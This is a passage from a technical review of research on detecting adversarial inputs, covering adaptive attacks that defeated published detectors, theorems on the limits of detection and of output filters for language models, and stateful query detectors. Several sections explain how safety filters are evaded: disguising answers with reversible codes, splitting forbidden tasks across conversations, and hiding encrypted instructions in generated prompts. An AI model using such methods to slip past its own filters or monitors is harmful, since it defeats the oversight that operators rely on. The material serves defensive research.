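In the best-known test of detectors, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers and considered three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows how the defender built it but doesn't have the detector itself, and one who knows everything about it.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade them. The developers had mostly tested them on weak attacks. For instance, a classifier that uses the outputs of a network's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack that also wasn't designed to evade the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%.

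The results for four of the detectors show how much it mattered whether attackers knew about the detector. "Distance" is the average straight-line distance between each altered image and its original.

| Detector | Attacks caught when the attacker ignores it | Distance without detector | Distance for an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "attack" class (MNIST) | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
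| Separate classifier for images (MNIST) | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Classifier for inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Variation under random dropout (MNIST) | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The detector in the top row, by Grosse and colleagues, caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of it, and the model classified half of the rest correctly. But the informed attack succeeded every time, and the average distance rose by only 10%. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, that distance is a change of about 0.08 per pixel instead of 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1.

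On CIFAR-10, this detector and the similar one in the second row did poorly even against attackers who ignored them. Catching 70% of attacks would have meant a false alarm rate of 40%. Their developers hadn't claimed that they would work on such pictures. The statistical detector that uses the last hidden layer also failed on CIFAR-10, rating the altered photograph as more typical of its class than the original in 80% of cases.

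The most resistant detector used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. It runs the network about 30 times with different neurons switched off and flags the input if the answers vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, so it would have seemed robust if they had stopped there. They then changed the attack's goal, and 98% of attempts succeeded.

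Even so, the dropout detector made the attacker's task harder. The attacker can't know which neurons will be off, so the alteration has to work on many slightly different networks. On CIFAR-10 the alterations had to be about five times as large, although people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten they hadn't completely broken.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected: Bypassing Ten Detection Methods" (2017) concludes that no known property separated adversarial examples from ordinary images in general. The detectors it tested had mostly learned to recognise side effects of particular attack methods, which an informed attacker could avoid.

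### Better tests, similar results

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers had tested almost none of the defences proposed by 2017 against adaptive attacks, but that by 2020 they were testing nearly all new ones this way. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from three leading conferences, including detectors and models meant to classify altered images correctly, and got around all of them. The developers of 12 accepted the results, and the developers of the other didn't reply.

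One of the 13 was a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the score for each class changes. Its reported detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that common attacks produce either unusually high confidence in the wrong class or scores that barely favor one class, and that the detector reacted to both. They made altered images whose class scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detection rate fell to 17%, and after a further refinement to 0%, below the false alarm rate. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten sources of noise, did no better.

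The developers' own adaptive tests had missed this because they often reused attacks designed for earlier defences. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no standard attack can replace studying each defence for its weaknesses. They caution that some of the ideas behind these defences may still improve robustness, but only a strong adaptive test could show it.

Combining detectors doesn't solve the problem either. He et al. combined three detectors on CIFAR-10 and flagged an image if any of them did. The average distance an informed attacker had to move an image rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small a change for people to see.

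Recent detectors also do worse against attacks designed to evade them. *TriScore* (2026) presents a detector that flags unusual inputs by combining several measurements, including how the model's answer changes when the image is transformed. At a false alarm rate of 5%, attacks that ignored the detector fooled the model and escaped detection on 16% to 77% of images, depending on the image classifier. Attacks that targeted both the model and the detector succeeded at both on 86% to 99% of images.

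These tests also show how easily a developer can underestimate an informed attacker. The attack had to balance fooling the classifier against escaping the detector. Against one classifier, it succeeded on 96% of images with the best balance, but on only 24% when it put far too much weight on escaping the detector. An attack that ignored the detector succeeded on 77%. A developer who tried only the badly balanced attack could have reported that *TriScore* withstands attackers who know about it.

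Language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four filters that had done well on fixed sets of known attacks. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the other. The researchers still recommend filters as one part of a defence because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic's system did much better in the 1,700-hour test described in the previous section, although that test covered only eight questions.

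### Attackers who know less

Real attackers rarely have a complete copy of the model and its detector, so *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that fail against fully informed attackers still work against those who know less. If they do, the tests described so far would be too pessimistic.

Carlini and Wagner tested the Grosse detector against an attacker who knew how it was trained but had neither the finished detector nor its training data. They split the training images in half and built the defender's system from one half and the attacker's copy from the other. The attacker then made altered images that fooled the copy, and 98% of them also fooled the defender's system.

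The average distance was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same attack on a model without the detector, so the detector added only 4%. Keeping the defender's model secret gave more protection in this test, since a fully informed attacker needed a distance of only 2.26. Carlini and Wagner say that people start to notice changes to digits at distances well below 5.

Attacks can also carry over between quite different detectors. He and colleagues built attacks against each of the three detectors in their combination and tried them on the other two. All the figures are for CIFAR-10:

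| Attack built to fool | Fooled the classifier for images | Fooled the classifier for inner layers | Fooled the statistical detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for images | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Classifier for inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Statistical detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

An attacker who guessed wrong about which detector was in use would still have evaded it between 18% and 96% of the time. Keeping the choice of detector secret could therefore protect an operator well or hardly at all.

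Other evidence is more favourable to defenders. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best attacks built on a copy typically succeed less than half the time, because two networks can process images differently even when they share a design. The high success rates in Carlini and Wagner's test depended on a very similar copy and on larger changes to the images. Text filters may also differ enough to make an attack built on one hard to transfer to another. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found in small tests that evading two safety classifiers required an attack aimed at each of them.

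A detector that fails against a fully informed attacker may still stop people who reuse published attacks, and many real attackers use even simpler methods. But a detection rate measured on such attacks is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against someone who can build a similar system or buy the same product. A criminal who expects a large payment from a single success may think that effort worthwhile.

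### A detector that measures power use

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) reports one of the highest detection rates of any recent detector. The detector protects small models that run on microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside many devices. It measures how much power the chip uses while the model processes an input. Paul and Zuzak expect an attack to cause unusual activity in the network, which would change the pattern of power use. A device's owner can measure this without access to the model's parameters, which the supplier may keep secret.

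The detector works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the operator records the chip's power use for about 100 ordinary inputs from each class, filters out noise, and picks one recording as the class's template.
2. The operator measures how closely the other recordings match the template, which gives the normal range for that class.
3. In service, the detector records the power use for a new input and compares it with the template for the class that the model has predicted.
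4. A statistical test estimates how likely such a match would be for an ordinary input. If the probability is below 1 in 100,000, the detector flags the input.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers with models for digits, small photographs and spoken commands. In 318,400 tests, including ordinary inputs and attacks made with three standard methods, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. It ran on the chip itself and took about 2.6 milliseconds per input, including the time to run the model.

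The standard attacks were not designed to evade AdvScan, and neither were the attacks of which the Grosse detector caught 98.5%. To test an informed attacker, Paul and Zuzak started with a strong attack and weakened it step by step until AdvScan no longer flagged the input. In 500 trials for each attack method, the weakened input never fooled the model.

This test only shrinks an ordinary attack, whereas an informed attacker would search for an input that meets both conditions, also changing which pixels to alter and by how much. In the stop-sign example, shrinking the original attack to 40% of its size would get it past the detector, but would lower the model's score only from +1 to +0.2, so the model would still recognise the sign. Someone who tried only this would conclude that no attack could meet both conditions, although an attack only 15% larger than the original does so easily.

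Other recent work sets a higher standard. *Learning to Verify* (2026) says that a credible evaluation should attack each detector directly. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses four attacks in its final tests, all designed to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time.

An attacker who knows about AdvScan, which measures power use in the model's last layer, might be able to evade it. Tramèr and colleagues produced altered images whose final class scores resembled those of ordinary pictures. If the chip's power use depends mainly on activity in the last layer, images like these might also produce a normal power pattern.

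Paul and Zuzak present evidence that attacks cause unusual activity, but part of it is weak. They found that 0s altered to make the model classify them as 6s produced very different activity in the last layer from ordinary 0s. Ordinary 6s would also differ from ordinary 0s, so this comparison doesn't show that the attacks are unusual among inputs the model classifies as 6s. The power measurements are better evidence because Paul and Zuzak compared each attack with the template for the class the model predicted.

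AdvScan may still be harder to evade than software-only detectors. An attacker can calculate exactly how a software detector's score responds to each pixel, but would have to measure or simulate a chip's power use, which is noisy. However, Paul and Zuzak assume that the attacker may have supplied the model and may know all its parameters. Such an attacker could probably obtain the same type of chip and practise on it.

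## What has been proved about the limits of detection

Each detector in the previous section may have failed because of its own design, so a better one might still succeed. Experiments can't rule this out, because there are always more detectors to try. A mathematical proof can cover every possible detector, as long as its assumptions hold.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Detecting altered inputs is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it looks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a detector that withstands changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, although this classifier may be far too slow to use. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier, since a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an altered photograph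 of a truck, while a robust classifier has to recognise the truck.

The theorem treats a model and its detector as one system, f, which either labels an input or rejects it. Take an ordinary input x with the correct label y. The system succeeds on x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version x̂ within distance ε, either gives the label y or rejects x̂. The "robust risk with detection" is the share of inputs on which the system fails:

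R_det(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor "reject" for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ]

Here d is the distance between two inputs. Rejecting an ordinary input counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything has a risk of 100%.

A classifier g has no option to reject. Its robust risk R(g, ε) is the share of inputs for which some version within ε gets a wrong label, which is 100% minus its robust accuracy. The theorem states that for any f there is a classifier g with

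R(g, ε/2) ≤ R_det(f, ε)

and that g makes no more mistakes than f on ordinary inputs. To label an input x̂, g does the following:

1. It runs f. If f gives a label, g gives the same one.
2. If f rejects x̂, g searches all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and gives that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, g guesses.

In a simple case, all possible pictures lie on a line, with a photograph of a truck at 0 and ε = 8. The system labels pictures from −3 to 3 as trucks, rejects those from 3 to 9, and labels those beyond 9 as cats. It succeeds on this photograph because it either correctly labels or rejects every picture within 8 of it.

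An attacker moves the photograph to 4, and the system rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, where the system accepts only pictures of trucks, so it answers "truck". If the attacker had moved the photograph to 6, the search would have covered 2 to 10 and might have found a cat, which is why the guarantee extends only half as far.

The general proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. If the altered input x̂ is within ε/2 of the original x, and the search finds an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂, then

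d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Since f succeeds on x, it correctly labels every input within ε that it accepts, including x′. The search always finds an accepted input, because x itself is within range and f accepts it. So g fails on an input at ε/2 only if f fails on the same input at ε.

The search makes the classifier slow, because a photograph has far too many altered versions to check one by one and nobody knows a quick way to find one that a neural network accepts. But the construction needs no extra training data, since it uses the existing detector unchanged.

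### Error-correcting codes and the converse

Error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise, follow a similar rule. Suppose a transmitter sends 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the result is neither 000 nor 111, so the receiver can tell there was an error. The receiver can correct one flipped digit by choosing the nearer codeword, so 001 becomes 000. But two flipped digits turn 000 into something like 011, which is nearer to 111, so the code can detect two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's theorem, the original photograph corresponds to the codeword and the attacker's change to the noise.

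Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust to changes of ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to anything within ε/2 of it. An attack that changes an input by up to ε can therefore succeed only if the classifier gives the same wrong label to everything within ε/2 of the altered input. But the point halfway between the original and altered inputs is within ε/2 of both, so a robust classifier labels it correctly and the detector rejects the altered input.

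The converse has a drawback that the original theorem doesn't. The detector rejects every ordinary input that lies close to a change of label, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, and 75.28% under attacks of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel. The converse would turn it into a detector for attacks of up to 16 steps, but the detector would reject about 18% of all ordinary images even though the classifier had labelled them correctly.

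Tramèr's theorem extends some known limits on robust classifiers to detectors. For example, Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust on certain tasks. By the theorem, the same limit applies to systems that can reject inputs, at twice the perturbation size. The theorem doesn't extend proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to find, because it guarantees only a slow classifier.

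### Testing whether a detector's results are plausible

Tramèr used the theorem mainly to check published claims about detectors. Researchers had tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors, so they had a good idea of what classifiers could achieve. If a detector's reported results implied a classifier far better than any known, either its developers had unknowingly made a breakthrough or their tests had overstated the detector's robustness.

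For instance, the results Miller and colleagues reported in 2019 for a CIFAR-10 detector amount to 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 in straight-line distance. By the theorem, this implies that a slow classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr could find reached 30%.

Most developers didn't report the robust risk directly, so Tramèr estimated it by adding up three kinds of error. Raghuram and colleagues' detector, for example, missed up to 19% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged up to 20% of ordinary images, while the model itself mislabelled 5%. That leaves an accuracy of at least 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56% at a distance of 4. The true accuracy may be higher, because the sum counts an image twice if it causes two kinds of error.

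Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one then available. The table gives results for eight of the 14, each named after its first developer. Limits marked "steps" apply to each pixel, and the others are straight-line distances.

| Detector | Images | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
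| Yin (2020) | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Lee (2018) | CIFAR-10 | 20 steps | 81% | 59% |
| Li (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 26 steps | 80% | 44% |
| Hendrycks (2017) | ImageNet | 10 steps | 76% | 30% |
| Xu (feature squeezing) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Roth (2019) | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 66% | 79% |
| Jha (2019) | ImageNet | 2 steps | 30% | 55% |

The implausible results arose mainly because most developers had tested only fixed attacks. Some had tried adaptive attacks, but probably not strong enough ones. Raghuram and colleagues reported good results on handwritten digits against adaptive attacks with a distance of up to 8.9. This is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often stay within the limit by replacing a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

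Only the detectors by Roth and Jha passed the check, but passing doesn't show that they work. Roth's is the noise-based detector whose detection rate Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to 0% in 2020. The check can catch implausibly strong claims, but a more modest claim can pass and still be false.

### Where robust classifiers stand in 2026

Better classifiers could have made some of the old claims plausible. Bunzel reports the best results as of July 2026 on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

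| Images | Limit on the change | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per pixel | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 straight-line distance | 87.28% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps per pixel | 62.12% |

Four of the eight claims in the earlier table still imply higher robust accuracy than the best classifiers reach, and at larger limits, even though robust accuracy can only fall as the limit grows. Lee's detector implies 81% at 10 steps and Li's implies 80% at 13, while the best classifier reaches 75.28% at 8. For straight-line distance, Yin's implies 90% at 0.85, while the best classifier reaches 87.28% at 0.5. On ImageNet, the detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel implies 76% at 5 steps, while the best classifier reaches 62.12% at 4. Miller's claim of 75% at a straight-line distance of 1.45 is harder to judge now, because the ranking uses a limit of 0.5.

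The true gaps may be larger, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit. Salvatore and colleagues point out that someone may still find a stronger attack that lowers it.

Certified defences avoid this uncertainty because their accuracy is mathematically guaranteed for every change within the limit. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both for CIFAR-10. The classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy against changes of up to 4 steps, so the converse implies that a slow detector could guarantee 39% at 8 steps. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector guaranteed 37% at 8 steps and was fast enough to use. With both limits doubled, the classifier guaranteed 33% and the detector 32%.

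The theorem didn't imply such a close match, because more computing time clearly helps with certification. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a classifier by checking every altered version of an input. But the match supports Tramèr's view that, with current methods, detectors can handle changes about twice as large as classifiers can, but not much larger.

### What the theorem leaves open

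The theorem shows that a fast and reliable detector would imply a robust but slow classifier, but it doesn't rule out such a detector. The slow classifier would be surprising only if more computation did little to improve robustness. If a very long search could produce much better classifiers, a good detector might exist without any breakthrough in practical classification.

Tramèr doubts that slow computation makes a classifier much more robust. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues analysed an artificial task in which a more robust classifier needed more training data, however much computing power was available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can produce a network that withstands attacks on all its training images but does much worse on new ones, which also suggests a shortage of data. The classifier in the theorem is further limited because it can use unlimited computation only when answering,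 not during training.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that computation at the time of answering can help in some cases. They constructed a task based on a long calculation that a computer can do only one step at a time. A question gives the state of the calculation at some step ℓ, and a valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps later. For example, if the question gives the state at step 1,000,000, any state from step 1,001,000 onwards is valid.

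An attacker can defeat any model that its developer fixes in advance by feeding the model's answers back to it as new questions. Each correct answer advances the calculation, until the model would need a state beyond those its developer had time to compute. Half of all ordinary questions are encrypted, so the defender cannot recognise the attack by its late step number. The attacker encrypts the attack with its own key, so it can check the model's answers.

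A defender who can compute after receiving the question continues the calculation for the required number of steps, without decrypting it. This takes only about the square root of the computation used for training. If training took a trillion steps, each answer would need roughly a million more steps.

This result assumes several advanced cryptographic tools and an artificial task. The extra computation doesn't use the trained model, so it differs from a language model reasoning for longer. Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply here, because the attacker may submit any input rather than a slightly altered one, and the defender is judged on how often it flags whole batches of questions. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) helps to explain the difference by distinguishing classification, where detecting errors and correcting them are equivalent, from some tasks with many valid answers, where recognising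 an attack is strictly harder than using extra time to answer it correctly.

Experiments on whether extra computation makes models more robust have had mixed results. Gluch and colleagues report that in 2022 Croce and colleagues tested image defences that do extra work on each input and found none more robust than an ordinary fixed model. In 2025 Zaremba and colleagues found that language models usually resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, though attackers could sometimes make them reason less or distract them. Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning could make models less robust if the attacker saw it. The evidence still favours Tramèr's test for image classifiers, but is less conclusive for language models.

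The theorem also needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for adversarial patches, the area of the altered block, does not. Suppose an attacker changes a block of 10 by 10 pixels in the top left corner of a 224 by 224 photograph, and then another in the bottom right. Each change has size 100, so the inequality allows a combined size of at most 200, but the smallest block that contains both is the whole photograph, or 50,176 pixels. Tramèr therefore leaves patches as an open problem.

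Prompt attacks fit the theorem's assumptions even less well. A count of changed characters obeys the triangle inequality, but jailbreaks and prompt injections needn't stay close to an original input. The theorem therefore gives no evidence on whether detecting these attacks is as hard as resisting them or easier.

### Recognising unusual inputs

Some of the detectors described earlier learn what normal inputs look like and flag anything else, an approach called out-of-distribution detection. This is attractive because the defender doesn't have to predict the attack. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, investigated when this approach can work.

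In these results, the detector trains only on normal examples. Detection is called learnable if some training method, given enough examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector, no matter what the abnormal inputs are or how common they are.

Fang and colleagues proved that no method can do this if normal and abnormal inputs may overlap. In an invented example, each input is a whole number. Normal inputs are spread evenly over 1 to 10 and abnormal ones over 8 to 17, so 8, 9 and 10 could be either. The best rule for these three numbers depends on how common abnormal inputs are:

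| Share of inputs that are abnormal | Errors if the detector accepts 8–10 | Errors if the detector flags 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 27% |
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 90% | 27% | 3% |

The training examples contain no abnormal inputs, so the detector can't learn from them which row applies or that the overlap starts at 8. Any rule it learns from them will be far from the best in some of these cases, and more normal examples won't help.

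The proof turns this into a test. Let α be the share of abnormal inputs. The problem is learnable only if the lowest possible error at every α equals

(1 − α) × (lowest error on normal inputs alone) + α × (lowest error on abnormal inputs alone)

In the example, both of these lowest errors are zero because a detector can accept everything or flag everything. The formula therefore gives zero for every α, but the table shows that at 50% no detector can have an error below 15%.

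Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when normal and abnormal inputs don't overlap, because the detector still has no examples of where abnormal inputs lie. Without overlap, standard fully connected neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are so many possible photographs that meeting it helps little in practice.

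Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some narrower situations, such as when the abnormal images clearly differ from the normal ones in both subject and style. A detector trained on photographs of animals could learn to flag X-rays, for example. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that developers need different ones for different situations.

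*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, reaches the same negative results using AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so adjusting the threshold can't get around the problem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the other negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, though it doesn't overturn the result that perfect detection is impossible when the inputs overlap. Under that definition, the detector still has to improve with more data, but not at one guaranteed rate for all cases.

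An attacker can create the overlap on purpose, although these theorems aren't about attackers. The false notice of new bank details described earlier overlaps with ordinary text in this way, so a detector of unusual text has nothing to flag. Such detectors can be expected to catch only conspicuous attacks, such as random strings added to a prompt. The theorems don't cover a defender who has examples of attacks, although those examples may not resemble the next attack.

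### Judging a language model's answers by their meaning

Operators of language models often use a second model to block harmful answers from the first. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no such filter can be fully reliable if it has to judge what an answer means.

Glukhov and colleagues' first argument concerns answers that contain computer programs. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, such as acting as a virus. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real machines or to answers of limited length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that malware detection has also proved very difficult in practice.

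Their second argument does cover answers of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can disguise its answer with any reversible code that the user describes.
- The filter sees only the disguised answer and doesn't know the code.
- A disguised answer is as harmful as the original if the user can decode it.

A filter might check the output of a model with only four possible answers, A, B, C and D, where D is forbidden. The user may have asked the model to swap A and D, so an "A" could mean D and the filter has to block it. The same applies to B and C. In general, the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

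This conclusion depends on requiring the filter to block any answer that might be a disguised harmful one, even if hardly any users have asked for a disguise. Real operators accept some misses to avoid blocking everyone, and the theorem doesn't limit the detection rate they can achieve. It also doesn't cover a filter that reads the user's request along with the answer, and so could see the instructions for disguising the answer. Glukhov and colleagues reply that working out what such instructions do can be as hard as analysing a program.

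They noted that models in 2023 often made mistakes when encoding text, but that tools for running code would remove this obstacle. The assumption about the model's abilities is therefore more realistic now.

A user can also divide a forbidden task into harmless parts, request each in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. Each answer is acceptable by itself, so even a perfect filter for single answers would let them all through. The user has to know how the parts fit together, which limits what a beginner could do. Even if a filter allowed only two different answers, a user could still extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters at eight digits each would take 8,000 conversations, which an operator might notice.

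Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat harmful answers as a security problem and control what users and outside sources can make the model do. A filter can still make attacks harder, but operators shouldn't rely on it to stop every attack.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter for a language model is usually smaller and faster than the model, because otherwise it would greatly increase the cost of every answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can leave the filter unable to recognise harmful prompts at all.

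One proof concerns a prompt filter that can query the model freely during training but has no access to its parameters, and that must let ordinary prompts through. It shows that for any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In one type, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Starting from 2 with n = 55, ten squarings give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. These ten squarings amount to finding the remainder of 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰. The creator knows that 55 = 5 × 11, and can therefore replace the exponent 2¹⁰ with its remainder after dividing by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which is 24. The remainder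 of 2²⁴ after dividing by 55 is also 16. Even for a billion squarings, the creator's exponent stays below 40. In real puzzles, n is so large that nobody else can factor it, so the solver has to do every squaring in turn.

The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that only someone who solves a puzzle can read it, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in a prompt written with a language model. A language model writes text by choosing at random among likely next words. The attacker replaces the random numbers behind these choices with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction, which look just as random, so the prompt reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction, but the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

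No ordinary model would do this, so although the theorem shows that no method of building fast, external filters can work for every possible model, it doesn't show that filters must fail for the models now in service. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones, as in 2016, when someone used a seemingly theoretical flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal more than $60 million.

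Ball and colleagues proved, under a weaker assumption, that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter given far more time than the model would fail. As with the undetectable backdoors described earlier, someone has to build this weakness into the model on purpose, so the result is most relevant to an operator who doesn't trust the model's supplier.

For an untampered model, the practical concern is a milder version of the same mismatch. A capable model may understand a disguised request that a small filter can't read, such as the misspelled text discussed earlier. A larger filter reduces the mismatch but costs more, and Ball and colleagues ask how the operator would know that such a capable filter was safe.

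They also considered filters that check the model's answers, and proved that harmful answers can be indistinguishable from harmless ones even to a filter more powerful than the model. To prove this, they had to construct both the model and a definition of harm under which recognising harm meant solving a very long puzzle. The theorem doesn't apply where people can easily judge whether an answer is harmful. Its setting is closer to one of their examples, a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer.

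Some filters rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them, to try to destroy any hidden instruction. Ball and colleagues linked this to watermarking, which hides a signal in text to prove its origin later. If a watermark can survive a kind of editing, an attacker can use the same technique to hide an instruction that also survives it.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that judgement has to be part of the model. This goes further than their theorems, which don't rule out filters that work well on particular models. The theorems also don't cover detectors that read a model's activations, such as the probe in Anthropic's system described earlier.

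In their guide for NIST (2025), Vassilev and colleagues warn that a filter built from a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. They recommend designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious users will sometimes produce malicious output.

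## What a series of queries reveals, and attacks that need none

Most of the detectors and proofs described so far deal with one input at a time. A company that runs its model as an online service can also compare inputs. This helps detect attackers who can only send queries, because they usually have to send many similar ones. It doesn't help if an attacker prepares the input on a different model and sends it once.

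### Why query attacks leave a pattern

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how every pixel affects the answer. Without a copy, the attacker has to send altered versions of a picture and see how the answers change. Testing a colour photograph with 150,528 values one value at a time would take 150,528 queries, and the results would hold only for very similar pictures. Practical attacks use shortcuts to reduce the number of queries but still need many.

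The number of queries an attack needs also depends on what the service returns. A confidence score shows the attacker whether a change helped, even slightly. If the service returns only a label, most small changes make no visible difference, and the attacker learns something only near the point where the label switches.

Vassilev and colleagues' figure of under 1,000 queries applies to efficient recent methods. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attacks with the harder goal of producing a particular wrong label. Depending on the attack, the average was about 1,000 to 67,000 queries on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and about 8,800 to 67,000 on ImageNet. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives Google's price for image queries as $1.50 per 1,000, so even 67,000 would cost only about $100.

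These queries resemble one another because the attacker compares neighbouring versions of one picture, moves in small steps and has to finish close to the original. An earlier version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the distance between consecutive queries in three attacks was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between randomly chosen ImageNet photographs.

### Two stateful detectors

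A stateful detector keeps a record of earlier queries and uses it to judge new ones. The version by Chen and colleagues works in four steps:

1. A small neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar numbers to a picture and to shifted, rotated or brightened copies of it.
2. The service stores these numbers under the customer's account.
3. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar queries from that account and averages their distances from the new one.
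4. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account.

The score is

s(x) = (1/50) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖

where E(x) is the list of 256 numbers for the new picture and the xᵢ are its 50 nearest predecessors. Because the detector averages over 50 pictures, a customer who uploads two similar holiday photographs won't trigger it. But an attacker also gets at least 50 answers from each account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures if they arrived in random order.

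Two standard attacks eventually succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is as early as the design allows, and the attacker would have needed a new account after each detection. The researchers then disguised the queries to look less alike. Their most effective attack succeeded 76% of the time and still triggered 97 detections.

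Banning accounts protects a service only if new accounts are hard to get. In an example by Li and colleagues, an attacker who switched accounts after every ban got answers to 322 of 328 queries. The service could compare each query with those from all accounts, but with a million stored queries, the 2019 design would take 12 seconds to check each new one, while the model takes about 50 milliseconds to answer it.

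Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues built, is much faster because it looks for exact matches between short codes:

1. It rounds the picture's colour values coarsely, which removes tiny changes.
2. It turns every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for larger pictures) into a hash, a code that changes completely if any value in the run changes.
3. It keeps 50 of these hashes, chosen by a fixed rule, as the picture's fingerprint.
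4. It rejects the query if more than 25 of the 50 hashes match those of any one earlier query, whoever sent it.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs of 20. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, or 0.7% of them, so the fingerprint usually stays almost the same. Unrelated pictures share very few hashes.

Blacklight detected all eight attacks on four image collections. It usually needed two to eight queries to detect an attack, and between 18 and 42 for the slowest one. When it rejected the queries it had detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

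| | 2019 detector | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
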